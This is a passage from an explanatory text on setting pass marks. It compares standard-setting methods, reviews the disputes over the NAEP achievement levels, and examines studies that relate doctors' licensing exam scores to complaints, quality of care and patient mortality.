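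One panel used the Angoff method. Another used the Nedelsky method, in which panelists decide which wrong answers to a multiple-choice question the minimally qualified candidate could rule out. The candidate then guesses among the remaining answers, so someone who can rule out two of four has a one-in-two chance of answering correctly. The third panel used Richard Jaeger's method, in which panelists decide whether *every* qualified beginner should be able to answer the question.

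The panels worked through three sessions, with different amounts of information about how real test takers had performed. Cross and colleagues found significant differences between methods and between sessions, but not between the two subjects. They concluded that the Angoff method, as modified in the second session, gave the most defensible cut scores, partly because of the failure rates they expected from each method. But preferring a method because its failure rate looks reasonable assumes some idea of what a reasonable failure rate is, and that idea has to be justified separately.

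The Nedelsky method can also lower a cut score without any change in panelists' beliefs. For a question with four answer choices, it allows only chances of 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1. A panelist who thinks the candidate has a 0.75 chance of answering correctly must choose 0.5 or 1. If the panelist chooses 0.5 for 40 such questions, the cut score falls by 40 × 0.25 = 10 points. Shepard reports that studies had consistently found lower cut scores with the Nedelsky method than with other methods based on judging questions.

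### Jaeger's review and a challenge to it

*A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) describes Jaeger's 1989 review of such comparisons, which covered 12 studies and 32 examinations. For each examination, Jaeger divided the highest cut score by the lowest, and the median ratio was about 1.5. He did the same for the percentage of people who would fail. Linn reports that those ratios ran from 1.00 to 29.75, with a median of 2.74. At that median, if the more lenient method would fail 10 percent of test takers, the stricter one would fail about 27 percent.

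The failure ratios are larger because many people may score between two cut scores. One of the studies, by Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros, used four methods to set cut scores for a 60-question reading test for eighth graders in Kansas. The methods gave cut scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48 correct answers. The highest is 1.7 times the lowest, but about 14 times as many students would fail with it, about 29 percent instead of just over 2 percent.

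These ratios exaggerate the effect of the method. A highest-to-lowest ratio is always at least 1, so even random differences between panels push it up. Linn describes a North Carolina study by Jaeger and others in which separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counselors set cut scores for the same tests. Depending on the panel, between 14.4 and 71.1 percent of students would have failed mathematics. If panels can differ this much, a comparison of two methods that used different panelists may mostly measure differences between the panelists.

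Bontempo and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by pooling more than 90 comparisons from ten studies. They measured how far each method's cut score lay from the Angoff cut score, in units of the spread among the Angoff panelists. The average difference was close to zero. When they allowed the true difference to vary between studies, only Jaeger's method differed significantly from the Angoff method, and it was stricter. They concluded that cut scores varied at least as much within a method as between methods.

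They warned that their sample was small, with little statistical power, and that many of the comparisons were not independent. Their finding also gives little reassurance to a board with one exam. Two methods can give the same average cut score over many studies and still differ by ten points on that exam, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Interpreting the disagreement

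Glass took the contradictions between methods as one reason to abandon cut scores. Specialists such as Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *Setting Performance Standards*, accept that panels are not searching for a boundary that already exists, but that doesn't make every cut score equally good. No method put more than 61 percent of Kentucky's middle school students at proficient in reading, so a cut score that put 95 percent there would need some other justification.

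Linn, like Shepard, accepts cut scores where someone has to pass or fail each candidate, as in licensing, but thinks "proficient" became meaningless as a way to report school results. This distinction seems right. Kentucky's 50-point gap is a much stronger argument against the state's labels than against licensing exams in general.

Another possibility is that the methods express different performance standards, since panelists sometimes answer plainly different questions. An Angoff panelist estimates what a minimally qualified teacher *would* get right, while a panelist using Jaeger's method decides what every teacher *should* get right. The second demand is higher, which fits the stricter results Bontempo and colleagues found. If the standards do differ, both cut scores might be accurate, and the board would have to choose between two policies.

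Different performance standards can't explain all of the disagreement, because panelists who share a standard still differ, and gaps in the probabilities the Nedelsky method allows can change a cut score on their own. A program could test the explanation by asking each panel to describe a student exactly at its cut score. If the Jaeger-Mills panel describes a much stronger reader than the bookmark panel does, the panels are using different standards. If they describe the same reader, at least one panel has misplaced that reader on the scale.

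Linn recommends treating the spread as a measure of uncertainty. For each Kentucky test, he uses the standard deviation of the three methods' percentages as the standard error for any one method. This error is 20.9 points for elementary reading and ranges from 4.3 to 26.4 across the 18 tests. His text gives an average of 10.8, but the figures in his tables average 12.9. Linn notes that even a 4-point error is large compared with the yearly progress that federal law would probably require of schools.

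Linn argues that the uncertainty remains even after a committee has weighed the results and recommended one cut score. Linn's example is three national test publishers, each of which had adopted its standards after much care and expense. By their standards, 24, 40 and 55 percent of fourth graders were proficient in reading.

Linn's approach is the most useful for a board that must choose a number, because it doesn't require knowing why the methods disagree. But the three methods are a small, deliberate selection, not a random sample of the methods Kentucky might have used, and the calculation gives a badly run exercise the same weight as a good one. The spread therefore shows roughly how serious the uncertainty is, but it doesn't set the limits of a reasonable cut score.

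### When the methods agree

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, describe a national licensing program that tried two methods with the same 40 panelists. The panelists agreed on a description of the minimally qualified candidate. Half then started with the Angoff method and half with the bookmark method. After the first round of each method, they saw the same kinds of data, including each question's difficulty and the share of candidates who would pass.

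The Angoff cut score was 59 percent of the available points and would pass 75 percent of candidates. The bookmark cut score was 55 percent and would pass 87 percent. Because the same panel used the same description with both methods, the difference probably comes from the methods themselves, which makes it more informative than a difference between separate panels.

If both methods had given 59 percent, the match would have been weaker evidence than it looked, because comparing two methods can only reveal errors they don't share. If the panelists' shared description were too demanding and raised every judgment by six points, both cut scores would be six points too high but would still match.

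Shared data has a similar effect. *Establishing Performance Standards and Setting Cut-Scores* (Rogers and Ricker, 2006) points out that discussion and information about pass rates tend to shift panels' focus from what candidates should be able to do toward what candidates already do. Two panels that see the same pass rates may therefore converge on a familiar pass rate, whichever method they use. The Kentucky committees saw all three sets of results, so the closeness of their cut scores to the bookmark results on 12 tests doesn't independently confirm the bookmark method.

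In one school district, three methods put the same cut score at 62, 63 and 66 percent. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl likewise say that such similarity supports the reliability of the results rather than their validity. Agreement would be stronger evidence if separate panels had worked from separately written descriptions of the same policy, without seeing each other's results.

### What a board can do with a range

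Jaeger advised using several methods and considering all the results together with "extra-statistical factors". Few programs do this, because it is expensive. A board that can afford it should first check how well each exercise was run. In the school district, one method had teachers estimate what share of students belonged at each level. The teachers had little training and no chance to revise their estimates, and the resulting cut scores would have put no student at the lowest level. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl gave that method little weight.

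For the cut score between the two lowest levels, the remaining methods gave 34 and 48 percent. The board was advised to aim for the middle because the two methods probably erred in opposite directions. The teachers may have wanted their students to look good, which would lower the Angoff result, and some may have put students at the lowest level who belonged one level higher, which would raise the other result. Without a reason like this, the middle is not necessarily the best choice, since averaging a sound cut score with an unsound one gives a worse result than using the sound one.

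Other specialists have suggested that boards decide in advance how much weight each method will get. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl object that nobody knows how good an exercise is until it has taken place. A board could instead fix the criteria in advance and apply them before anyone calculates the pass rates, so that it can't find faults only in the methods whose results it dislikes. It would then have to leave out checks that depend on pass rates. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl used such a check in the licensing program, where they favored the Angoff result partly because its pass rate was closer to past results.

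The choice within the remaining range of cut scores depends on which mistakes are worse. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty, in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, note that in military job testing, passing an incompetent recruit can endanger lives, while failing a competent one hurts a volunteer force that needs people with rare skills. A licensing board could likewise choose 59 percent because incompetent practitioners injure people, or 55 percent because competent candidates who are wrongly failed lose their livelihood. The board should publish both ends of the range and how each would affect the pass rate. Under Standard 11.16, it may not choose a cut score in order to license a certain number of people.

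The same experts recommended both 55 and 59 percent for the same test. A board that chooses 59 can therefore tell a candidate who scored 57 that it considered the evidence and decided to be cautious, but it can't tell her the experts found that competence begins at 59.

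## The US national school assessment: a respected test with disputed achievement levels

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969. It reports on groups of students, and no child passes or fails. In 1990 its governing board began setting cut scores anyway, to tell the public how many students were doing well enough. Experts have argued about these achievement levels ever since, and some critics who want to abolish the levels still rely on the test.

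### Three levels

At first NAEP published the percentage of students who answered each question correctly. In the 1980s it began summarizing results as scores on a scale, which runs from 0 to 500 in reading and mathematics. States that accept certain federal school funds must take part in those two tests every two years, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *National and International Educational Assessments*.

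A scale score doesn't tell a governor whether 218 is good. The National Academies (2017), in *Setting Achievement Levels*, trace the demand for an answer to the 1980s, when a federal commission warned that schools were failing to prepare students for a technological society and governors asked for better report cards. Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board in 1988 and told it to set achievement goals. In 1990 the board adopted three levels, whose later wording appears in the National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999):

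- Basic: partial mastery of the knowledge and skills that proficient work requires
- Proficient: solid academic performance, with competence over challenging subject matter
- Advanced: superior performance

Each of these performance standards needs a cut score in each of the three grades tested (4, 8 and 12), which makes nine cut scores per subject.

### The evaluators the board dismissed

The board started with mathematics in 1990 and hired three specialists, Daniel Stufflebeam, Richard Jaeger and Michael Scriven, to evaluate the process. Education Week (1991) reported that their contract was worth $11,000 and that the board asked them to continue after it expired. Their 1991 draft called the process "insufficiently tested and validated, politically dominated, and of questionable credibility", and the board dismissed them. Ravitch (2018) excerpts the letter by the National Superintendents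 Roundtable that contains this quotation in *The Letter I Wrote About Changing NAEP Achievement Levels*.

The National Research Council cites their review among those that found NAEP had too few questions testing the knowledge its Advanced level described. With so few of these questions, students would have had difficulty showing that they had reached that level.

The dismissal does not show whether the cut scores were valid, but a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, supported the draft's criticism. *Educational Achievement Standards* (1993) judged the board's 1990 approach procedurally flawed. The board had repeated the whole exercise in 1992, and GAO acknowledged that the new procedures were much better. But it still thought the approach unsuited to NAEP because nobody had shown that the levels meant what the board claimed.

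### How the board set the 1992 levels

The board hired the testing company ACT to set new levels in mathematics and reading. About 60 panelists per subject met for five days. For questions with a right or wrong answer, they used the Angoff method, estimating how likely a student on the border of each of the three levels was to answer correctly. They did this in three rounds and compared results between rounds. For longer written answers, which graders scored on a four-point scale, panelists picked out real answers that seemed typical of a borderline student.

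Under the recommended cut scores, 18 percent of fourth graders scored Proficient or better in mathematics and 25 percent in reading. No more than 5 percent reached Advanced in any grade in either subject.

### The 1993 case against the levels

The National Academy of Education, a society of education scholars, already had a panel evaluating NAEP's state-by-state tests, and in 1992 the panel's job expanded to include the board's new levels. Linn, whose work on Kentucky appears above, was one of its chairs, and Shepard was its principal investigator. In *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) concluded that the levels were unreasonably high and advised dropping both the Angoff method and all reporting of the 1992 results by level.

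They first argued that the Angoff method depended on judgments that were "virtually impossible to make". Edward Haertel, a measurement specialist, later explained one reason. The borderline student has exactly the skills in the written description, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that no real student has, so even long experience with real students isn't enough to guide the estimate. Education Week (1993) reported the panel's finding that the judges could not keep a consistent view of that student.

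If so, the ratings should be inconsistent. Shepard and colleagues checked this by calculating the cut score separately from different kinds of questions. The table gives some of their results, as reprinted in the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), with the percentage of students who would reach each cut score in parentheses.

| Test and level | Kinds of question compared | Cut score from the first kind | Cut score from the second kind |
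|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 mathematics, Basic | Right-or-wrong and extended answers | 210.4 (61%) | 266.5 (6%) |
| Grade 12 reading, Proficient | Right-or-wrong and extended answers | 293.6 (48%) | 362.6 (1%) |
| Grade 4 mathematics, Basic | Multiple choice and short answer | 190.8 (80%) | 218.3 (52%) |
| Grade 8 mathematics, Proficient | Multiple choice and short answer | 294.6 (24%) | 296.1 (23%) |
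| Grade 4 mathematics, Basic | Easy and difficult | 187.4 (82%) | 205.8 (66%) |

Most fourth graders reached at least the Basic level in mathematics if the cut score was based on right-or-wrong questions, but almost none did if it was based on extended answers. The panelists used different methods for these two kinds of question, which could explain some of the gap. But they used the Angoff method for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and the cut scores for Basic still differed by 27.5 points. For Proficient in eighth-grade mathematics, however, the cut scores for these two question types nearly matched.

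Panelists should expect fewer correct answers on hard questions, but the NAEP scale already allows for difficulty, so their ratings of easy and hard questions should imply about the same cut score. Suppose 90 percent of borderline students would answer an easy question correctly and a panelist estimates 80. That estimate implies a lower cut score, because students who get the question right 80 percent of the time are weaker. If 30 percent would answer a hard question correctly and the panelist estimates 40, the estimate implies a higher cut score. Panelists who pull their estimates toward the middle in this way will produce the pattern in the table. The National Research Council counts this pattern as an inconsistency, which seems right, while the National Academies treat it as what the Angoff method should produce.

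Disagreement among the panelists was a smaller problem. In the last round, the standard deviation of their mathematics cut scores was between 12.7 and 18.5 points, on a scale where students in one grade have a standard deviation of about 40. If 20 panelists rated each grade, a standard deviation of 14 would give a standard error of 14 / √20, or about 3 points. Discussion among the panelists makes this figure too small, but a new panel would probably still have changed the cut score much less than a new mix of questions.

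Researchers then compared the levels with evidence from outside the panel. Shepard and colleagues ran four field studies, each with more than 1,000 fourth and eighth graders. One background study compared NAEP's levels with teachers' and researchers' ratings of students' performance, and others compared NAEP results with other standardized tests and an international assessment. According to the National Research Council's summary, the cut scores for Proficient and Advanced were consistently too high when judged against such evidence. More students did well on Advanced Placement examinations, which high school students take for college credit, than NAEP's Advanced level would suggest.

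In another check for the panel, Edward Silver and Patricia Ann Kenney asked 14 mathematics educators to sort the questions into Basic, Proficient and Advanced using the written descriptions. The National Academies (2017) report in *Validity of the Achievement Levels* that all but one of the official cut scores fell outside the range this sorting implied. This mismatch is evidence against the descriptive assumption, though it doesn't show whether the descriptions or the cut scores were wrong.

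Shepard and colleagues also objected to the board's adjustment of the mathematics cut scores by one standard error, because they thought it implied a precision that the cut scores did not have.

### The replies

The board kept the levels and combined the cut scores from the different kinds of question into a weighted average. The result depends on how much weight each kind gets. With invented weights, the Basic cut score for fourth-grade mathematics would be about 213 if extended answers counted for 5 percent of the average and about 222 if they counted for 20 percent, even though the students and the performance standard would be the same.

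ACT had evidence supporting the cut scores. It found no statistically significant difference between cut scores from different sets of questions, or from the same questions in a different order. It also checked whether students at each cut score had at least a 65 percent chance of correctly answering the questions that the ratings assigned to that level. They did for 514 of 619 questions (83 percent). That is a fair result, though it was weaker for Advanced (72 percent), and some agreement was built in because the cut scores came from the same ratings.

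Reckase, who helped run the exercise, rejected the charge that the task was impossible. He argued that teachers and members of the public do mentally complex things every day, and that complexity only determines how much training they need. The panelists had relevant experience, received extensive training and felt confident in their work. Reckase is right that a task can be complicated without being impossible. But confidence is poor evidence of accuracy, and evidence from the easy and difficult questions suggests that the panelists' estimates were systematically off.

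ACT offered several possible causes for the differences between question types, including the sample of written answers that panelists saw, insufficient training, and differences in the parts of the subject tested. Haertel thought that different kinds of question might legitimately need different standards. If so, the gap does not indicate an error, but the average combines two standards and may match neither. The National Academies noted in 2017 that the gap still had no definitive explanation.

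Defenders also argued that the critics' comparison methods were flawed. The National Research Council lists Ronald Hambleton and Mary Lyn Bourque, Kane, William Mehrens and Robert Brennan among those who published counterarguments. A teacher's rating is also a judgment, as open to challenge as a panelist's, and it may reflect a year of classwork that NAEP doesn't test. Students who take Advanced Placement examinations have usually spent a year preparing for one subject. The council was inconsistent in using Advanced Placement as a reason to disbelieve the NAEP results, because it had warned readers that NAEP's "advanced" has no bearing on how many students succeed in Advanced Placement courses.

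Even so, to explain why the NAEP levels looked too high in several separate comparisons, the flaws in those comparisons would all have to bias the results in the same direction. This could happen if teachers' ratings and other tests reflect what good students do now, while the board wanted levels that expressed what students *should* be able to do. An aspirational standard is not wrong just because few students reach it. On this view, the two sides disagreed about the policy assumption, which no comparison with current performance could settle.

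### The science levels and the 1999 report

The board's conduct a few years later weakened that defense. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, reviewed the earlier evaluations for its 1999 report and examined how the board had set levels for the 1996 science test.

ACT used much the same Angoff procedure, and very few students reached Proficient or Advanced. The eighth-grade panelists complained that they weren't confident they agreed on how students at each level should perform. ACT brought them back, and they lowered their cut scores. In February 1997 a board committee decided that the results were still unreasonable. It compared these results with an international science test, Advanced Placement results and NAEP levels in other subjects, and recommended changing seven of the nine cut scores. The board left no record of how it chose the size of each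 change.

The board then needed descriptions of each achievement level to match the new cut scores. A first group of science educators looked at the questions on either side of the cut scores and declined to write the descriptions, because the questions no longer fitted the board's definitions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. A second group described what students at each level had done on the test, and the board published those descriptions as what students "know and are able to do".

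The board reversed the usual order. It first chose scores that put a reasonable share of students at each level, and educators then wrote descriptions of the levels to match. A description written this way is almost certain to fit its cut score, which makes the descriptive assumption easy to satisfy, but that fit is no reason to think the level is good enough for any purpose.

The council called the procedures "fundamentally flawed". It said the results were not believable and varied with the type and difficulty of the questions, and it cited research showing that panelists had trouble estimating how borderline students would perform. It recommended replacing the process and using the existing levels only provisionally, with clear warnings. It also acknowledged that there was no proven alternative.

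The council's explanation for the high Advanced cut scores is less convincing. It suggested that panelists might round a 0.95 chance up to 1.00 and so demand too much. Such rounding would make the cut score based on easy questions higher than the one based on difficult questions. But in fourth-grade mathematics in 1992, the Advanced cut score was 258.2 based on easy questions and 281.0 based on difficult ones.

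### Rejecting the levels and keeping the test

Shepard and colleagues measured the contradictions between cut scores in points on the NAEP scale. Their argument depended on the scale being sound, since a gap of 56 points is alarming only if the points are meaningful. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who sat on the governing board from 1997 to 2004, called the achievement levels a failed experiment and wanted the board to report only scale scores.

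As a compromise, the council argued that reports should concentrate on changes over time, because the percentage above a cut score can show whether students are improving even if the cut score is in the wrong place. This works for the direction of a change but not for its size, which depends on where the cut score is, as *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021) notes. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 and every student gains 5 points. The share above a cut score at the old average rises from 50 to 55 percent, while the share above a cut score 80 points higher rises from 2.3 to 3.0 percent. Newspapers could report the same gain as solid progress at the first cut score and stagnation at the second.

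At the Advanced level, the critics also faulted the test itself. In ACT's 1992 review of the mathematics descriptions, three reviewers said that none of the published questions represented Advanced work in twelfth grade. They searched the whole question pool and found no suitable ones there either.

### What "Proficient" does not mean

The most common mistake about NAEP is reading Proficient as "at grade level". According to Ravitch, Betsy DeVos, then education secretary, claimed that two-thirds of students were below grade level in reading. NAEP's own graphs carried a note that Proficient "does not represent grade-level proficiency", but competency over challenging subject matter.

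In 1992, 25 percent of fourth graders were Proficient or better in reading, and 59 percent were Basic or better. Someone who equates Proficient with grade level would conclude that 75 percent were behind, including the 34 percent who had reached Basic but not Proficient. The data don't show whether students in that middle group were behind. As Davidson explains in *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, written for the governing board, the United States has no common definition of grade level. Each state sets its own expectations, and most states' cut scores are lower than NAEP's.

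The board's wording has encouraged the confusion. Its original 1990 definitions referred to readiness for the next grade until the board removed those references in 1993. The definition the council quotes still describes "solid academic performance for each grade assessed", which a reasonable parent could take to mean grade level. When the board revised its policy after the 2017 evaluation, it renamed the level "NAEP Proficient", as the principals' association NAESP reported in *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*. The new name may stop readers from confusing the level with a state's "proficient", but they still can't tell from it what the level means.

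In a 2011 Education Week commentary, James Harvey argued that the Proficient level was unreasonably high and that Basic was the better benchmark for state tests. A reply in the same publication, *Commentary Gave False Picture of NAEP Proficiency* (2011), argued that he relied on decades-old findings and ignored a later, more favorable evaluation of the internal and procedural evidence. Favorable evidence of those kinds can't show that Proficient is the right benchmark for a state. Harvey's conclusion about Basic also doesn't follow from evidence that Proficient is too high.

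### Still on trial

In 1994 Congress made the levels provisional until the commissioner of education statistics decides, after an evaluation, that they are "reasonable, valid, and informative to the public". They were still provisional after several evaluations, and Jack Buckley, while commissioner, started another to settle their status, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017).

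A National Academies committee carried out the evaluation. It reviewed the records from 1992, compared the procedures with professional standards from both 1992 and the time of the evaluation, and considered later research. It assessed reliability using the old analyses and did none of its own. Some of the records were too vague for the committee to tell why people had made particular decisions, and it was reluctant to judge those decisions so long afterward.

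The committee's verdict was milder than those of 1993 and 1999. It said the Angoff method was still widely used and accepted that there is no true cut score. *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading*, a National Academies brief on the report, called for more work on validity and on alignment, meaning whether the test questions match the skills in the descriptions. The 1992 cut scores for reading and mathematics were still in use, except in twelfth-grade mathematics, where the board had set new ones for 2005.

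In its response to the recommendations, the National Assessment Governing Board (2018) agreed to review the levels periodically and to connect NAEP with more outside measures. Its *Achievement Levels Work Plan* aims to build evidence that would justify ending the trial. In 2022, reviewers compared the descriptions with what students at each level could do. Davidson reports that the results gave some confidence in all the descriptions except the one for Advanced in twelfth-grade mathematics, the level for which the 1992 reviewers couldn't find suitable questions. In August 2023 the board passed a resolution encouraging the statistics agency to link NAEP data with other sources.

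Davidson's report, written after that resolution, uses Kane's categories of procedural, internal and external evidence. The external evidence includes a study that followed students who took the twelfth-grade mathematics test and found that those at higher achievement levels were more likely to go to college. Almost any cut score on a good test would produce that result. For twelfth grade, the board has also chosen scores to estimate whether a student is academically prepared for college, which ties those scores to a criterion.

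The achievement levels still had trial status when Davidson wrote her report. She left it to the commissioner to decide whether to end that status, and stated that the report did not address whether the cut scores were correct. A commissioner who accepted all of the report's evidence would still need another basis for judging whether the cut score for Proficient is reasonable.

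## Doctors' examination scores and their patients: evidence from later performance

Medicine has much better data on later performance than NAEP does. Insurers and regulators record what doctors do for years after their exams, and since the 1990s researchers have linked those records to exam scores. Most of these studies have found that doctors with higher scores give somewhat better care. This is good evidence that the exams measure something patients need, but weak evidence for any particular cut score, because care that improves steadily with the score is equally consistent with a cut score of 60 or 70.

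### Family doctors in Quebec

Robyn Tamblyn of McGill University helped introduce Quebec's first mandatory clinical licensing exam in 1990. She later told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that nobody had any information at the time on whether such exams predicted what doctors did in practice.

*Association between licensing examination scores and resource use and quality of care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 1998) followed 614 family physicians, who had passed the exam between 1991 and 1993, through their first 18 months of practice. Quebec has public health insurance, so the researchers could see the services that 1.1 million patients received. Better doctors might attract patients who already look after themselves, so the researchers adjusted for the care the same patients had received in the 18 months before the doctor started.

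For each standard deviation increase in exam score, doctors referred 3.8 more of every 1,000 patients to specialists, sent 6.6 more of every 1,000 women aged 50 to 69 for mammograms, and prescribed 2.7 fewer inappropriate medications per 1,000 elderly patients. These differences are small. If the lowest-scoring doctors had matched the highest-scoring ones, 121 more of the study's 83,391 women aged 50 to 69 would have had a mammogram.

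*Association between licensure examination scores and practice in primary care* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2002) extended the work to 912 family physicians and 3.4 million patients, with four to seven years of follow-up, and found that the differences lasted. A test taken at the end of medical school still predicted mammography rates years later, about as well as the family medicine exam did.

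Tamblyn admitted to CMAJ that her indicators were a very small selection. Some are also ambiguous, since a doctor who refers more patients may be careful or may be unsure what to do.

### Complaints about doctors

Complaints are a more direct sign that something has gone wrong. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (2007), Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues studied all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practice in Ontario or Quebec. In this exam, examiners watch candidates assess people trained to act as patients. By March 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints, and 17 percent of the doctors had at least one.

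The table divides the doctors into four equal groups by their communication score. The last column adjusts for the doctor's sex, specialty, country of training and province.

| Communication score | Upheld complaints per 100 years of practice | Rate relative to the top group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 457 | 4.26 | 1.52 |
| 457 to 518 | 2.92 | 1.13 |
| 519 to 575 | 2.68 | 1.06 |
| Above 575 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

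Communication scores were related to complaints, but scores for taking a history, examining the patient and solving problems were not. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended that Canada set a minimum standard for communication. Their data are a sound reason to count communication toward a license, but they don't show what the minimum should be.

The researchers reasoned that because a licensing exam is supposed to detect a required level of ability, there might be a score below which complaints were frequent and above which they were rare and fairly constant. For communication scores, they found no significant departure from a straight line. A straight line would also give the bottom group in the table a much higher complaint rate than the others, because that group includes scores as low as 31.

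Measurement error in the communication score could still have hidden a threshold. The score came from three or four encounters, and its reliability was about 0.41, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. With a standard deviation of 91 points, that gives a typical error of 91 × √(1 − 0.41), or about 70 points. A doctor whose true score was 450 could easily have received 380 or 520. If complaints did jump at 450, errors that large would have made the jump look more like a gradual change.

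The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the exam, also paid for a wider study. *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009) compared scores with 12 outcomes, and the overall score on the written exam was related to six of them. No score predicted whether doctors chose cost-effective drugs for high blood pressure. Male doctors with higher written scores were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics do not treat, while the trend among female doctors was the opposite.

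The largest effect was in Ontario, where a written score two standard deviations lower was associated with more than six times the risk of failing a peer review. However, only 15 of the 208 reviewed doctors failed. The researchers compared seven scores with 12 outcomes, or 84 combinations, so they should expect about four "significant" results by chance, a risk they acknowledged.

### Deaths in Pennsylvania hospitals

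The American studies have looked at patient deaths. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, which links British doctors' exam results to professional sanctions, describes 2014 research by John Norcini and colleagues on foreign-trained doctors in the United States. Those who had done worse on the USMLE had more patients die about a decade later.

Norcini and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a study of 196,881 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, who worked at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, reanalyzed the same records in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (2025). Patients who share a doctor or a hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so they used a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals.

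The study covered 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals and 150,907 of their patients, who had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic lung disease between 2017 and 2019. The model adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses, doctors' sex and country of training, and how many such patients each doctor and hospital treated. An exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6 percent lower odds that the patient would die in the hospital (95 percent confidence interval, 1 to 11 percent).

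About 26.6 of every 1,000 patients died. Odds 6 percent lower would mean about 25.0 deaths per 1,000, or 1.6 fewer. That difference is meaningful over a doctor's career, though the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect.

Abulela and colleagues conclude that their results support using the exam for licensing decisions, but they say they did not look for a particular score at which the relationship becomes important. They assume that each additional point has the same effect on the odds of death at every score, so in their model going from 214 to 218 lowers the odds as much as going from 240 to 244. In 2025 a committee raised the Step 2 cut score from 214 to 218, but the study doesn't favor either number.

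Confounding is another limit, because hospitals don't assign patients or jobs at random. Doctors with high scores may get jobs in hospitals with more nurses and better equipment. Abulela and colleagues had no data on staffing or technology, and hospitals accounted for 12 percent of the variation in deaths, compared with 5 percent for doctors. If high scores mostly lead to jobs in good hospitals, a higher cut score would save few lives, because weaker hospitals would still have too few nurses and the same equipment.

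### The people who never practice

All the family doctors in the Quebec studies had passed their exam. Abulela and colleagues warn that the true link between scores and performance is probably stronger than the one they measured, because their data don't include doctors who never passed.

The lack of outcome data on people who failed is a worse problem for judging a cut score. If doctors who barely passed are harming patients, outcome data can show that the cut score is too low. But the best evidence that it is too high would come from people who narrowly failed and would have been good doctors, and they never treat patients. A board that relies on outcome data will therefore find reasons to raise its cut score more easily than reasons to lower it.

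A licensing board can come closest to testing its cut score by looking at the people who barely passed. In a second article for The Bar Examiner, Kane (2002) wrote that a cut score seems to be working reasonably well if most new practitioners perform satisfactorily and the least prepared seem barely satisfactory. If even the least prepared are doing well, the cut score may be too high, although the board would be guessing about people who failed, whose practice it has never observed.

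Canada has a few such people. While it was introducing the clinical skills exam, it licensed 52 doctors in the complaints study who never passed it. They practiced for an average of 6.5 years each, or about 340 years in total. At the average rate of 3.1 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, they would have had about 10 upheld complaints. At a rate 50% higher, they would have had about 16, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

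Researchers also lose track of low scorers, the people they most need to follow. Tamblyn and colleagues could not match 8.6 percent of exam takers to the medical registers. These people averaged 437 on the clinical skills exam, compared with 518 for those who were matched.

### Judging the criterion

Kane objects to relying on outcome data because a criterion needs a validity argument of its own. Doctors in Ontario had 3.67 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, and doctors in Quebec had 1.65. This gap is more likely to come from differences in how readily patients complain or how regulators handle complaints than from differences in the quality of the doctors. It is also larger than the gap between the best and worst communicators, so a complaint rate depends on a good deal besides the doctor's competence.

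Different criteria can also lead to different judgments of the same care. *Does higher performance in a national licensing examination predict better quality of care?* (2024) describes surgical patients of 56 Ethiopian anesthetists who had taken the national licensing exam. On average, the anesthetists met 69 percent of the standards for safe practice, and three in five patients had at least one critical incident. Yet the average patient satisfaction score was 85 percent. A board would probably think its cut score was high enough if it judged by patient satisfaction, but not if it counted critical incidents.

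Even a good criterion may not show what level of performance is good enough. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a 2008 study by Holmboe of doctors who took an exam to renew their board certification, an additional credential for specialists. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 17 percent more likely to receive all three recommended diabetes checks than patients of lower-scoring doctors. Even doctors who scored above 600 provided all three checks only 40 percent of the time. If the performance standard were that patients nearly always get all three, no cut score on this exam would separate doctors who meet it from doctors who don't.

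Kane thought that using actual performance in practice as the criterion for a licensing exam was generally not feasible. He proposed instead that a panel read several essays by each of 50 to 100 candidates and rate each candidate's work on a scale where 3 is a clear fail, 5 just meets the performance standard and 7 is a clear pass. The program then relates these ratings mathematically to scores on the whole exam, and the cut score is the exam score that corresponds to a rating of 5.

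Complaint rates have no equivalent of that 5, but the essay criterion is itself part of the exam, so the method can't show that people who write good essays serve clients well. The ratings may also depend on which essays the panel sees. Kane warned that panelists who read only poor work are likely to set a lower cut score to avoid failing everyone.

### Where the curve bends

Kane proposes finding upper and lower bounds with a dose-response curve, which in medicine shows how an effect changes with the amount of a drug. For a licensing exam, the dose is the score and the response is what happens to patients.

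Suppose that before an exam became compulsory, a state let everyone who took it practice medicine, whatever their score. Years later, the state counts these doctors' serious errors per 1,000 patients. The table gives two invented results.

| Exam score | Errors if the slope is steady | Errors if the curve bends |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | 32 | 40 |
| 55 to 59 | 30 | 39 |
| 60 to 64 | 28 | 30 |
| 65 to 69 | 26 | 18 |
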